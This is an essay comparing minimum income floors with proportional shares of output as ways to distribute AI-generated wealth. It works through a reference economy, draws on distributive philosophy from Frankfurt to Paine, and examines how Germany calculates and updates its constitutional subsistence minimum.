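# Minimum floors and proportional shares as human claims on AI-produced wealth

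## What a floor and a share are, with one example worked through both

Proposals for sharing the wealth that artificial intelligence (AI) produces mostly take one of two forms. A floor guarantees each person a minimum standard of living, whatever the size of the economy. A share is a claim to a fixed fraction of a stated total, such as national output or the stock of AI companies, so the payment rises and falls with that total. A floor rests on the idea that everyone should have enough, and a share on the idea that everyone owns part of the whole. But the first difference a drafter meets is practical, because a floor and a share that cost the same today can cost very different amounts in twenty years.

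Most households live on wages, and wages make up a shrinking part of what the American economy produces. The labour share, the percentage of output paid to workers as compensation, was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the peak at 66.2%, in late 1960. Most of the fall came too early for AI to have caused it, and Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports one economist's view that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. Still, the income that no longer goes to wages goes to owners of capital, and ownership is concentrated. The wealthiest tenth of US households hold nearly three-quarters of all wealth and the bottom half about 2%, according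 to survey figures in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

AI could carry this much further. The capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, has historically ranged from 20% to 40% in developed countries. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that it would rise towards 100% once production no longer depended on human labour. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach the same limit in a formal model, but only where AI can perform every essential task. If some essential tasks still need people, workers move into them, their scarcity keeps them well paid, and the labour share settles above zero. A smaller labour share also need not mean lower pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would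 raise average US wages while the labour share fell, though inequality would widen. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) derives conditions under which labour income survives even as automation becomes nearly complete. The entitlement would therefore insure people against a collapse in labour income that may not happen.

Some would nevertheless fix it early, while people still have the leverage that work gives them. Workers can strike, and governments need their taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) compares a state that no longer depends on its citizens' work to states that live on resource income and respond less to the people they govern. Huang and Manning warn in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that if a basic income comes only after wealth has concentrated, its recipients will have "minimal bargaining power to ensure its adequacy or stability".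 In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) want AI taxes in law before governments lose the incentive to pass them. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suspect that this argument is too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Those transfers are some evidence for their view, but they exist in societies where most voters work and expect to grow old, so they are weaker evidence about a society that needs hardly anyone's work.

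### The terms

The payer is whoever must meet the entitlement, whether a state, a company, a fund or the owners of AI systems. The claimants are the people the payer owes. A floor needs an amount per person, while a share needs a fraction and a base, which is the total the fraction applies to. The base can be output, profit, capital income, company stock or a physical resource, and a percentage means very little until the reader knows which.

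Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require large AI companies to give 50% of their stock to a public fund. The fund would pay Americans 5% of its value each year, according to Ifeng's *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), a Chinese survey of seven such plans. The yearly payout would equal 2.5% of the companies' value. Divided among 340 million people, that is about $74 each for every $1 trillion the companies are worth. To pay everyone $15,000 a year, the companies would have to be worth about $204 trillion. The same survey describes an American pilot scheme that gives laid-off technology and marketing workers about $1,000 a month for a year. This payment is a set sum, like a floor, and is not a percentage of anything, but only a small group receives it and only for a limited time.

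Indexation automatically raises a payment in line with prices, wages, output or another measure. The choice of measure can determine whether a law creates a floor or a share. Without indexation, inflation erodes a floor. At 3% inflation, $15,000 in 25 years will buy what a little over $7,000 buys today. Indexing the floor to prices preserves its purchasing power, so it remains a floor. Indexing it to output per person makes it a share, even if the statute calls it a floor. If the payment starts at $15,000 and rises in step with output per person, its total cost stays at the same percentage of output.

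### What "universal basic income" leaves open

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The definition doesn't specify the amount, and people who use the term set it in different ways.

Trammell and Ho treat UBI as a share, "a given percentage of GDP" (gross domestic product, the usual measure of national output). They add that if GDP were exploding, "universal high income" might be a better name. Elon Musk also predicts a "universal high income", but he gives neither a percentage nor an amount in the remarks collected in Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026). Others take UBI to mean a fixed amount. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, for years a supporter of UBI, now prefers to give people access to AI's productive power "instead of a fixed cash payment".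 That contrast would be much weaker if UBI meant a percentage of output, because the payment would already grow with what AI produced.

"Dividend" is no more reliable as a label. In ordinary company law, a dividend comes out of profits and varies with them. Yet The AI Pledge for Humanity, a public campaign for UBI, asks for an "AI dividend" that it describes as "a permanent, unconditional income floor". Alex Bores, then a Democratic candidate for the US House of Representatives, used the same term for payments that would begin if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) lists funding sources, including a tax on AI use and stakes in the leading AI companies, but gives no amount per person or fraction of any total. The displacement trigger determines when payments start, but not whether they are a floor or a share.

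Growiec and colleagues argue that a UBI fixed in money terms would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, and they consider tying it to output, disposable income or the capital stock. In one version of their model, the total paid out is T = u × Inc, where Inc is the disposable income of the whole economy and u is a fraction between 0 and 1. This is a share with disposable income as its base. Universal basic capital gives every person income-producing assets and some control over them, though it usually limits their sale. It needs no indexation rule because the payments follow the capital stock automatically.

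A drafter can tell whether most proposals are floors or shares by asking what would happen to the payment if output doubled next year and prices stayed the same. It would not change under a floor, but would double under a share of output.

### The two formulas

Let N be the number of claimants, F the floor per person in a year, Y the base and s the share. Then:

- the floor costs the payer F × N, and each person receives F;
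- the share costs the payer s × Y, and each person receives s × Y / N.

The two pay the same when s × Y = F × N, which gives the crossover point

Y = F × N / s.

The share pays more than the floor only when the base is larger than this. A rule that paid whichever was larger would pay the floor up to that crossover and the share above it.

If the population N grows while Y stays the same, the floor costs the payer more and the share gives each claimant less. The cost F × N assumes that the payer sends everyone the full amount. A floor that only tops up low incomes costs less at first, but its cost rises towards F × N as wages disappear. A budget based on the years when most people still earn can therefore understate what the scheme will cost when people need it most.

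### The reference economy

The reference economy is an invented one with 340 million people and yearly output of $30 trillion, or about $88,000 per person. A floor of $15,000 per person costs $5.1 trillion, which is 17% of output. The fair comparison is therefore a share of 17% of output, which also pays each person $15,000 today. This puts the crossover at present output, so neither scheme starts with an advantage.

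Now let output change, with population and prices constant and the floor still at $15,000.

| Yearly output | Floor, per person | Floor, part of output | Share, per person | Share, part of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $21 trillion (30% lower) | $15,000 | 24.3% | $10,500 | 17% |
| $30 trillion (today) | $15,000 | 17% | $15,000 | 17% |
| $60 trillion (double) | $15,000 | 8.5% | $30,000 | 17% |
| $300 trillion (tenfold) | $15,000 | 1.7% | $150,000 | 17% |

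In the slump, the floor protects claimants completely, so the whole loss falls on other uses of output. Output falls by $9 trillion but the floor still costs $5.1 trillion, so the amount left for other uses drops from $24.9 trillion to $15.9 trillion. That is a fall of 36% in an economy that has shrunk by 30%. With a share, the amount left falls by 30%, the same as output, and each claimant loses $4,500.

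The boom reverses this. When output grows tenfold, the floor takes only a very small fraction of it, and the rest of output grows nearly twelvefold. Under the share, the payment and the rest of output both grow tenfold. Output takes about 78 years to grow tenfold at 3% a year, about 24 years at 10%, and just under nine years at 30%.

The 17% rate makes the two schemes equal at the start, but a negotiator could well choose another. A 10% share would pay about $8,800 per person today and would overtake the $15,000 floor only when output passed $51 trillion. Claimants who accepted it would give up more than $6,000 a year now for a stake in growth that might not come. A 25% share would pay about $22,000 today, and the floor would pay more only if output fell by more than 32%, to below $20.4 trillion. Choosing a rate therefore partly means choosing the output level at which the share overtakes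 the floor, and people who expect different levels of future output will value the same share differently.

The $5.1 trillion is a gross figure, since many recipients would also pay the taxes that fund it. The table also assumes that neither scheme changes output, although heavy taxes on capital might slow investment or drive it abroad. Such effects would change the amounts, but a floor would still fix the payment and let its size relative to the economy vary, while a share would do the reverse.

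The example gives three tests for any proposed floor or share. One is who bears the consequences of a wrong forecast. Nobody drafting an entitlement in 2026 knows whether output will be $21 trillion or $300 trillion when people come to depend on it. If output is $21 trillion, the payer bears the shortfall under a floor, and the claimants bear it under a share.

A floor is also easier to check than a share. A claimant can check a $15,000 floor against a bank statement. Checking a 17% share also requires a trustworthy figure for the amount being shared, and a payer that reports its own profits has some room to understate them. Either entitlement may need new terms when circumstances change, but a procedure that lets people repair it can also let others cut it.

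The last test is what the entitlement is worth in a much larger economy, one that produces $300 trillion a year, or about $882,000 per person. A floor that has kept up with prices still buys the same basket of goods, but it may not buy things in limited supply, such as a home in a crowded city, once other people have ten times as much to bid. The share grows in proportion to output per person and pays each holder $150,000 a year, but it costs the payer $51 trillion a year, compared with $5.1 trillion for the floor.

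## Whether people are owed enough or a part of the whole

Almost everyone who writes about distribution thinks that people should not go hungry in a rich society. That belief supports a floor but not a share, because someone can want every person fed, housed and treated when ill and still see nothing wrong in a few people keeping the rest. The case for a share needs a further reason, such as a claim to own part of the wealth or a fear of what those few could do to everyone else.

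### The case for enough

Sufficientarianism is the view that justice is about everyone having enough. Harry Frankfurt gave its best-known statement in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). He held that people who object to economic inequality are usually troubled by the fact that some people have too little. If everyone had enough, he argued, it would not matter morally that some had more than others.

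In one of Frankfurt's cases, ten people each need five units of food or medicine to stay alive, but there are only forty units. Equal portions give everyone four units, and all ten die. Giving five units to each of eight people saves eight lives, so the equal distribution is the worst one available.

Frankfurt's example, in which forty units can keep only eight of ten people alive, works against anyone who puts equality above everything else, but hardly anyone does. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of welfare, would also save the eight, and so would an egalitarian who cares about survival as well as equality. The egalitarian could add that the ten should draw lots, which would give each of them a four-in-five chance of living. The example also assumes scarcity. With a hundred units, everyone could have five and fifty would be left over, and the example doesn't settle who should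 get the fifty. A very productive economy would mostly face the problem of dividing such a surplus.

A sufficientarian must also decide how to compare ways of helping people below the threshold. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, lists Frankfurt among the supporters of a "headcount" version, which aims to bring as many people as possible up to the threshold. Headcount makes sense when four units of food keep a person alive no better than none, but an income below the threshold is still better than no income. With $15,000 to spend and a threshold of $15,000, a government could lift fifteen people over the line from $14,000, or one person from nothing. Headcount favours the fifteen. It can even favour taking money from the destitute to push others over the line. Adding up everyone's shortfall does not settle the choice, since the total drops by $15,000 either way. To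 give priority to the person with nothing, a drafter has to give extra weight to the deepest shortfalls.

Frankfurt's "enough" is well above subsistence. In the passage Shields quotes, people have enough money when it is reasonable for them to be content with no more, because whatever distresses them about their lives does not come from having too little money. By that standard, many people far above any official poverty line do not have enough. A floor of $15,000 in the reference economy would probably leave a great many people without enough.

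### Whether anything matters above the threshold

In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), Roger Crisp tries to show that concern for the worse off stops at some point. He begins with the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This view avoids an awkward implication of egalitarianism. If everyone could be at welfare level 9, or half at 99 and half at 100, an egalitarian has to say the first outcome is better in some way, although it is far worse for everyone.

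But the priority view can favor small benefits to many well-off people over relieving the misery of a few. In Crisp's example, ten people live in misery at level 1 and 15,000 people flourish at level 98. Raising the ten to level 51 has a moral value of 37,750 on Crisp's illustrative weights. Giving each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate would raise them by one level and has a value of 45,000, so the priority view favors giving the chocolates. A defender of priority could reply that numbers should count for less among people who are already well off.

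Crisp answers that reply with his Beverly Hills case. Ten Rich people are at level 80 and 10,000 Super-rich people are at 90, and a supply of fine wine can raise either group by two levels. A rule that discounts numbers steeply enough to block the chocolates may give the wine to the ten Rich, which Crisp finds absurd. He sees no reason to favour the Rich even if the groups were the same size. His explanation is that special concern for the worse off rests on compassion, and that an impartial, compassionate observer would feel none for people who already have enough. In *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) later agreed with the philosopher Larry Temkin that the groups' names are misleading, because the levels do not represent money and a millionaire in agony can be below the threshold.

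Crisp's example may persuade largely because wine is trivial. He invites readers who find it trivial to substitute something that matters. The benefit could instead be ten more years of healthy life, with only enough treatment for one of two equally large groups. Without treatment, one group will die at 80 and the other at 90. Many people would treat the first group. Crisp would apparently have no reason to favor that group, since he suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is "plausibly more than enough" for any being. But he admits that an observer who knew of trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth might set the threshold much higher. If what counts as enough depends on what is possible, a minimum floor has to rise as the economy grows, and it begins to behave like a share.

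Crisp gives people below the threshold absolute priority for any benefit that is not trivial. Suppose the threshold is 25, one person is at 22 and everyone else is at 26. Under Crisp's principle, raising that one person to 24 is better than raising everyone else to 100, however many of them there are. Crisp accepts this result. Carl Knight, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, calls such priority excessive and would weigh sufficiency against other aims. Knight's objection is hard for anyone drafting a budget to answer, because a payer bound by Crisp's principle would have to fund every nontrivial benefit to people below the threshold before spending anything on anyone else.

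Paula Casal, in "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007), distinguished two claims that sufficientarians tend to make together. The positive thesis is that it matters that people live above some threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that certain other principles of distribution, such as equality and priority, do not matter. One can accept the first without accepting the second. According to Farrelly's summary in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them.

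The negative thesis looks weakest when the surplus is large. Suppose that everyone in the reference economy already has enough and that AI then adds $10 trillion a year. One law gives all of it to a single person, while another divides it into 340 million payments of about $29,400. Under the negative thesis, neither equality nor priority is a reason to prefer the second law.

Sufficientarians have two answers. Crisp suggests that utilitarianism could apply above the threshold, and a utilitarian would normally divide the money because one person could get little use from $10 trillion. That gives the right result here, but only because dividing the money increases total welfare. It would give the other 340 million people nothing if the one recipient somehow enjoyed the money more than all of them together would. The other answer is that people at the mercy of a trillionaire do not have enough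 independence. This is more persuasive, but it makes having enough depend on how much other people have, a comparison sufficientarians wanted to avoid.

Shields gives up the negative thesis. On this account there are weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and once they have it, the reasons for benefiting them further change but do not disappear. The difference is easier to see with a function w(x), the moral importance of one more unit of benefit to a person at level x:

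- on the priority view, w falls steadily as x rises;
- on Crisp's view, w falls until x reaches the threshold and is flat above it;
- on Shields's view, w can go on falling above the threshold, but at a different rate or for different reasons.

Schooling is a plausible example. Children need enough of it to run their own lives, and beyond that, more matters largely because they will compete with one another for places and jobs.

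Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, doubts that a mere change in how much further benefits matter past a threshold deserves its own name. She ties the threshold to needs, which can be fully met. Once a starving stranger has eaten enough, more food does no further good, and any reason to give the stranger something else must come from another principle. Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, objects that Shields says too little about how to weigh the different reasons and does not establish why there should be a shift at all. Pierre-Étienne Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, reads Shields as agnostic about inequality above the threshold, not indifferent to it. In reply to critics, Shields (2017) insists that his principles include a concern with distribution once everyone has enough.

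Shields's position is the most defensible of these for someone drafting an entitlement, but also the least specific. It supports securing a floor first, then considering the remaining wealth for reasons other than those that justify the floor.

### Claims to nature and to a joint product

Ownership could justify a proportional share. If people own part of what AI uses or produces, they can claim a share whether or not they need it, just as the co-owner of a house is still owed her part of the rent when she has enough money without it.

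The oldest version of this argument starts from natural resources, which nobody made. John Locke held in 1689 that a person could take things from nature by working on them, at least where there was "enough, and as good" left for others. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso. *Enough and as Good* (Kogelmann 2018) describes how the proviso divides libertarians. Right-libertarians think it restricts the first owners little or not at all, while left-libertarians think it entitles everyone to an equal share of unowned resources.

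Robert Nozick gave the best-known right-libertarian reading of the proviso in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his reading, an owner may take a resource as long as this leaves nobody worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use. Nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. But a researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials may refuse to sell it, because other people are no worse off than if the drug had never existed. AI companies would presumably compare themselves to the researcher. Nozick thought the baseline of open use was so low compared with what an economy with private property produces that owners would breach the proviso only in a catastrophe or on something like a desert island. According to the website Natural Rights Libertarian's account of Nozick, people born after others have taken all the land have no complaint,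 because capitalism offers them at least as much economic opportunity as they lost.

For most people without property, that opportunity has meant wages. If AI made their work worthless, they would have neither wages nor the freedom to hunt and farm on open land, and some could fall below even Nozick's baseline. His proviso would then give them a claim, but a small one, because it would only restore them to the baseline and would not grow with the economy.

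The baseline can be challenged. Widerquist (2024), in *The Problem of Property*, objects that Nozick's proviso ignores significant harms and gives workers nothing in return for their claim to the land. G. A. Cohen asked why open access should be the only alternative that counts, when people might have done better by owning the land jointly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* points out that Nozick sometimes compares whole systems of property, although his theory is supposed to judge individual acts.

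Hillel Steiner reads the proviso as a right to an equal share. People who take more than their share of natural resources owe the others for the excess, even if the others live better than hunters did. Peter Vallentyne, in *Left-Libertarian Theories of Justice*, traces such theories back more than two centuries. They require anyone who appropriates a resource to get the permission of the other members of society or pay them significantly for it. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, concludes that each person's entitlement is unconditional. Henry George's *Progress and Poverty* (1879) proposed something similar in practice, leaving land in private hands but taxing away its rent.

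An equal share of natural resources may be worth less than a floor. Suppose, for illustration, that natural resources earn 5% of output in the reference economy. That is $1.5 trillion, or about $4,400 per person, less than a third of the $15,000 floor. If output grew tenfold and resources still earned 5% of it, each person's share would be about $44,000, while Nozick's baseline would still require the same payment as before.

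The argument also covers only part of what AI companies own. The land under a data centre and the metals in its chips are natural resources, but people designed the chips and wrote the software. George would have let the owners keep whatever their own work and investment added.

An argument from joint contribution goes further. Nobody could build a modern company without the language, science, laws, roads and trained workers that other people supplied. Sanders makes a version of this argument when he says AI companies built their systems on humanity's collective knowledge. In 2000 the economist Herbert Simon estimated that society contributes up to about 90% of income in rich countries.

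This argument makes it difficult to set a rate. Suppose that output would fall by 90% without inherited knowledge and institutions, and by 80% without the machines that present owners paid for. Both figures could be true, but they add up to 170% of output. When production needs several things at once, the loss from removing one does not measure the share its supplier deserves. The argument therefore makes it hard for owners to claim the whole product, but leaves the size of everyone else's share open. The basis for claims also changes with time. Someone born in 2060 will have contributed nothing to the AI systems of 2026 and will have to claim as an heir. The same will be true of the children of today's shareholders, so a lack of contribution is no reason to prefer their claim over anyone else's.

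### Paine's shared earth and fixed payments

Paine combined several of these arguments in *Agrarian Justice*, a pamphlet he wrote in the winter of 1795–96 and addressed to the government of revolutionary France. He argued that the uncultivated earth was the common property of the human race. Cultivation made private ownership unavoidable, since nobody can separate an improvement from the ground it improves, but he held that only the improvement belongs to the owner. Every owner of cultivated land therefore owes the community a "ground-rent". Paine added a condition much like Nozick's, that nobody should be worse off under civilisation than before it, but unlike Nozick he thought that millions of people in Europe already were. For wealth other than land, he argued from joint contribution, writing that "Personal property is the effect of society".

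Paine proposed fixed sums, although these premises suggest giving each person a fraction of the rent. Everyone would receive £15 at age 21, and £10 a year for life from age 50. Paine called the money "a right, and not a charity", and rich people would receive it too because it replaced an inheritance that belonged to everyone.

The money would come from estates. Paine put England's national capital at £1,300 million and estimated that one-thirtieth of it, about £43.3 million, passed to new owners each year through deaths. He set the natural part of this property at a tenth, so the fund would take £3 million of the £30 million that went to direct heirs. He would take a further tenth of the £13.3 million that went to more distant relatives and strangers, making a fifth in all, or £2.67 million. The fund would receive about £5.67 million a year, and Paine expected the payments at 21 and after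 50 to use £5.35 million of it.

Paine's fund would have collected a share of the estates passed on each year but paid claimants fixed sums. If the value of English property had doubled, the same rates would have raised £11.3 million, and each person would still have been entitled to £15 and £10. If it had halved, the fund would have raised about £2.8 million, little more than half of what it had promised to pay. Paine's justification, that people own the earth in common, explains why the money is theirs but not why they should receive it as a fixed £10 a year.

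A sufficientarian who expected rapid growth might also choose a proportional share over a fixed floor, because the share would soon pay more than enough. A drafter therefore cannot infer the form of payment from the principle stated in a law's preamble, and someone who rejects Paine's theory of property can still support his pension.

### Inequality and domination

The argument from domination applies regardless of who made or owned anything. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers hold that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's life at will, so even a kind master dominates a slave. People with very large fortunes can have this kind of power, because they can buy newspapers, fund candidates and decide where whole towns will find work.

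A floor reduces employers' power over workers, because people with a secure income can leave an employer who mistreats them. But where few people work for wages, the greater danger is the power of whoever pays that income. If someone's entire income comes from one payer, whether as a floor or a share, that payer has power over them unless it is unable to cut the payment.

A fixed floor and a proportional share differ in how they affect the gap between the richest and everyone else as output grows. In an extreme version of the reference economy, nobody earns wages and the richest 1% receive everything the entitlement does not pay out. At today's output, each of these 3.4 million people has about $7.3 million a year and everyone else has $15,000, a ratio of about 490 to 1. If output grows tenfold, the ratio stays the same under a 17% share but rises to almost 5,800 to 1 under a $15,000 floor.

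A ratio of 490 to 1 does not protect people against domination, though, and the gap in dollars still grows tenfold under the share. Votes attached to the public's stock, limits on political spending, or a cap on fortunes, which Ingrid Robeyns defends in *Having Too Much* (2017), would address the power of the wealthy more directly than a payment. Laws that keep wealth out of politics may make moderate fortunes harmless, but relying on them to contain great fortunes assumes that the wealthy cannot get the laws changed, which becomes harder to believe as the gap widens.

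### When everyone could be far above the threshold

If output in the reference economy grew tenfold, a floor of $100,000 per person would cost $34 trillion a year, or 11.3% of output. That floor is well above most ideas of enough, and it would leave almost nine-tenths of output for other purposes.

The positive thesis applies in full until people actually receive the money. An economy can be that productive while some of its members have nothing, and their poverty would be harder to excuse because ending it would cost the others so little. Once everyone has enough, sufficiency supports no further claims unless the threshold rises. Frankfurt's example of ten people no longer applies, since there is plenty for everyone. Nozick's proviso requires nothing more either, because everyone is far above the baseline. Crisp's Beverly Hills case then describes the whole society, and whether to accept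 a floor alone depends largely on whether one shares his reaction to it.

Claims of ownership still hold under abundance because they don't depend on need. Steiner's equal share of natural resources would be worth more if those resources earned more. The argument from joint contribution would apply to a larger product, but it still would not determine what proportion people are owed.

Robeyns argues for limiting wealth to protect political equality and to meet urgent needs. Once everyone has enough, no urgent needs remain, but the argument from political equality still applies, and it is stronger if the largest fortunes have grown faster than everything else. Abundance probably strengthens this argument more than any other for going beyond a floor, and a yearly payment satisfies it less than it satisfies the others.

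Casal argues that once everyone has enough, people lose their best excuse for damaging the environment and harming other species. This is a problem for shares of output in particular, because they give every claimant a financial interest in further growth, including harmful growth that people no longer need.

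## Setting a floor that people can claim in court

A law that promises everyone "a decent standard of living" is hard to enforce in court because a judge would have to decide what counts as decent, what it costs this year and which office should pay. Many judges would decline. A drafter can settle most of this in advance by specifying what people receive, how to calculate and update it, and who pays. South Africa's constitution expressly guarantees access to food, water and housing, but this has proved harder to enforce than the right to a minimum that German judges derived from human dignity, even though Germany's constitution contains no such list.

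### Goods, money or services

A floor can be a list of goods. India's National Food Security Act of 2013 entitles most of the people it covers to five kilograms of grain a month. Anyone with a scale can check the ration, and if the price of grain doubles, the government bears the cost. But a grain ration doesn't help someone who needs bus fare, and its terms go out of date. The act covers up to 75% of the rural population and 50% of the urban population, and the government has continued to calculate those numbers from the 2011 census. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera estimated in 2020 that using the old census left out more than 100 million people.

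Money is cheaper to deliver and lets people decide what they need, but it leaves them exposed to rising prices. Suppose rents rise by 60% while everything else becomes 10% cheaper, which could happen if AI made most goods cheaper but couldn't increase the supply of land. If the average household spends a third of its budget on rent, average prices rise by about 13%, and a $15,000 floor indexed to them becomes $17,000. A claimant who spends half of the floor on rent now needs $18,750 to live as before, so they are $1,750 short even though the payer followed the index exactly.

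Services work best where needs differ greatly. If one person in twenty needs medical treatment costing $60,000, the average cost is $3,000 each. Paying everyone $3,000 in cash would leave the sick person $57,000 short, while guaranteeing treatment would cost the payer the same and cover everyone. The quality of a service is hard to enforce, though, because a court can easily see that a payment is missing but will find it much harder to judge whether a hospital with a two-year waiting list still provides the treatment the law guarantees. Altman's preference for giving people access to AI's productive power would also create a claim to a service, but anyone who needed food would first have to find a buyer for that access.

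Germany combines all three. Its basic benefit for job-seekers consists of a monthly sum for food, clothing and other everyday needs, separate payments for rent and heating, health insurance, and occasional help with things like furniture for a first home. Paying rent separately protects claimants from rising rents, but only as long as the payment rises with them. The job centre used to cover the full rent in the first year of a claim. Since July 2026 it has paid no more than 150% of what the local authority considers reasonable, according to Landkreis Darmstadt-Dieburg's *Die neue Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende*. A tenant whose rent is higher has to make up the difference, usually from the money for food.

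### How Germany calculates the minimum

In 2005 the Hartz IV reform set the monthly sum at €345 for a single adult in western Germany. Children under 14 received 60% of that, or €207. Several families sued, and their cases reached the country's highest court.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* combined two articles of the constitution, one protecting human dignity and one making Germany a social state. The judges held that together these articles give every person in need a right to the means of physical existence and to a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life. Parliament must give effect to this right and cannot abolish it.

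The judges held that the constitution sets no exact amount, so a court can reject a figure only if it is evidently insufficient, and they did not think €345 was. They examined the method of calculation far more strictly. Parliament must assess people's actual needs with reliable figures and a comprehensible calculation, and it must have a factual reason for any departure from its chosen method.

The rates failed that test. In *The Fundamental Right to the Guarantee of a Subsistence Minimum*, Egidy attributes this mainly to missing statistical work. Officials had started from a survey of household spending and made deductions for luxuries such as furs and gliders without checking whether poor households bought any. They had left out education altogether, and they had set the children's rate at 60% without studying what children need.

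The court left the old rates in force and gave parliament until the end of 2010 to replace them. The new monthly rate for a single adult was €364, up from €359. A right to a proper calculation doesn't guarantee a larger payment. People with unusual recurring needs gained more, because the court let them claim the extra cost immediately.

The method still starts from the spending survey, which covers about 60,000 households every five years. For single adults, statisticians remove people who live entirely on benefits, then take the poorest 15% of the remaining one-person households. They calculate this group's average spending in each category, and parliament decides which categories count, excluding alcohol, tobacco and cars, for example. The latest complete calculation used the 2018 survey and took effect in January 2021, according to the ministry draft *Referentenentwurf Regelbedarfsstufen-Fortschreibungsverordnung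 2026* (Sozialpolitik aktuell, 2025). The counted spending came to about €435, which the ministry updated to €446.

This ties the floor partly to how other people live. Once low-income households start paying for internet access, the cost enters the calculation without an expert having to declare it a necessity. The judges wanted this kind of connection, and observed that a dignified minimum is different in an information society than it was before.

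A survey records what poor people spend, which may be less than they need. If they put off going to the dentist, the floor will include too little for dental care. The charity Caritas told the court that the low spending of "hidden poor" people in the reference group, who qualified for benefits but did not claim them, lowered the result. Parliament's deductions add to the problem. An average budget works because people who spend more than average on shoes can spend less on something else, and every deleted category leaves less room for that. In 2014 the court accepted the revised rates but warned that parliament had little room for further deductions.

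The method also depends on most poor households living on something other than the floor. If AI ended most wage work, excluding everyone who lived on benefits would leave a reference group made up largely of people with capital. Including benefit recipients would not help, because their spending would depend on the last payment and the calculation would reproduce that amount. Setting the floor at 60% of median income, a common poverty line in Europe, would work even worse. Once most people had no other income, the floor would be the median income, and each recalculation would cut it by 40%, from $15,000 to $9,000 and then to $5,400.

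A priced list of goods avoids this circularity. In Britain, researchers at Loughborough University ask groups of ordinary people to agree on what a household needs for an acceptable standard of living, and then price it. This method would still work if nobody earned a wage, though the result depends on the groups' judgement and a government may reject it as too generous.

### Keeping the amount up to date

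The original law tied the German benefit to the state pension between surveys. Pensions followed gross wages, contribution rates and a "sustainability factor" that reflected the balance between pensioners and contributors. Pensions did not rise in 2005 or 2006, so the benefit stayed at €345 regardless of prices. The court rejected the link in 2010 because those factors have nothing to do with what a person needs to live. It also required parliament to respond promptly to price rises.

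Since then, a mixed index has updated the amount in years without a new calculation. If p is the yearly change in the prices of the goods that the benefit should cover, and w the change in net wages per employee, the benefit changes by

0.7p + 0.3w.

If prices rise 2% and wages rise 5%, the payment rises 2.9%, so recipients gain a little purchasing power, though less than workers do. The formula works less well if wages fall. If prices rise 2% and wages fall 10%, the formula would cut the payment by 1.6%. German law does not let the update reduce the payment, so recipients would get the same number of euros while prices rose.

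A boom would expose the same weakness. If prices in the reference economy stayed constant while output and wages both grew by 10% a year, the German formula would have raised a $15,000 floor only to about $30,000 by the time output had grown tenfold. If all the growth went to owners of capital and wages stood still, the floor would stay at $15,000. A drafter who wants the floor to follow society's standard of living therefore needs a measure of that standard other than wages.

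The timing of adjustments also matters. In January 2022 the German rate for a single adult rose by only €3, to €449, because the index covered an earlier period of low inflation. Prices then rose by about 7% over the year. Böker (2026), in *BSG verweigert Rechtsschutz*, estimates that recipients living alone fell short of the minimum by several hundred million euros in 2022 and again in 2023. This is a critic's calculation, and claimants who challenged the 2022 rates lost in the Federal Social Court. Parliament had meanwhile added a second step to the formula to account for the latest quarter's prices. The rate rose to €502 in 2023 and €563 in 2024. Then inflation fell and the formula produced less than €563, but the rule against cuts kept the rate there. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung zur Fortschreibung der Regelbedarfsstufen für das Jahr 2026* (2025) kept it unchanged for another year.

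In September 2026 the government proposed to abolish the second step. It expected this to save about €78 million a year in support for job-seekers (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Haushaltsbegleitgesetzes 2027*, 2026). IamExpat's *German cabinet agrees to replace Bürgergeld with Neue Grundsicherung* gives a figure of about 5.2 million recipients for November 2025, so the saving would be roughly €15 a year per recipient. In November the Bundestag, the German parliament, went much further and voted to freeze the rates until mid-2028 (Klose, *Grundsicherung*, 2026).

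The rate for a single adult will then have been €563 for four and a half years. If prices rise by 2% a year, it will by then buy only what about €515 bought at the start. The freeze has some justification, since the 2024 increase was larger than the later formula supported. But the results of the 2023 spending survey are now available, and the government told the Bundestag in 2026 that the law requires a new calculation once that happens. The Greens have asked about a recalculation "without consequences", according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fragen nach Deckelung der Regelbedarfe* (2026). Bertram (2026), in *Grundsicherung*, asks whether the freeze is constitutional, using the example of an eight-year-old who receives €390 a month. On the reasoning of 2010, €563 is probably not evidently insufficient, but Parliament may find it harder to defend applying its own method and then ignoring the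 result.

### Who must pay

The 2010 judgment is most useful to drafters on the question of who must pay. The judges held that the state cannot leave a person in need to rely on voluntary help, whether its own or anyone else's. Parliament must pass a statute that gives each citizen a specific claim against a specific institution. Setting money aside in the budget is not enough, because that does not give an individual the right to sue for it.

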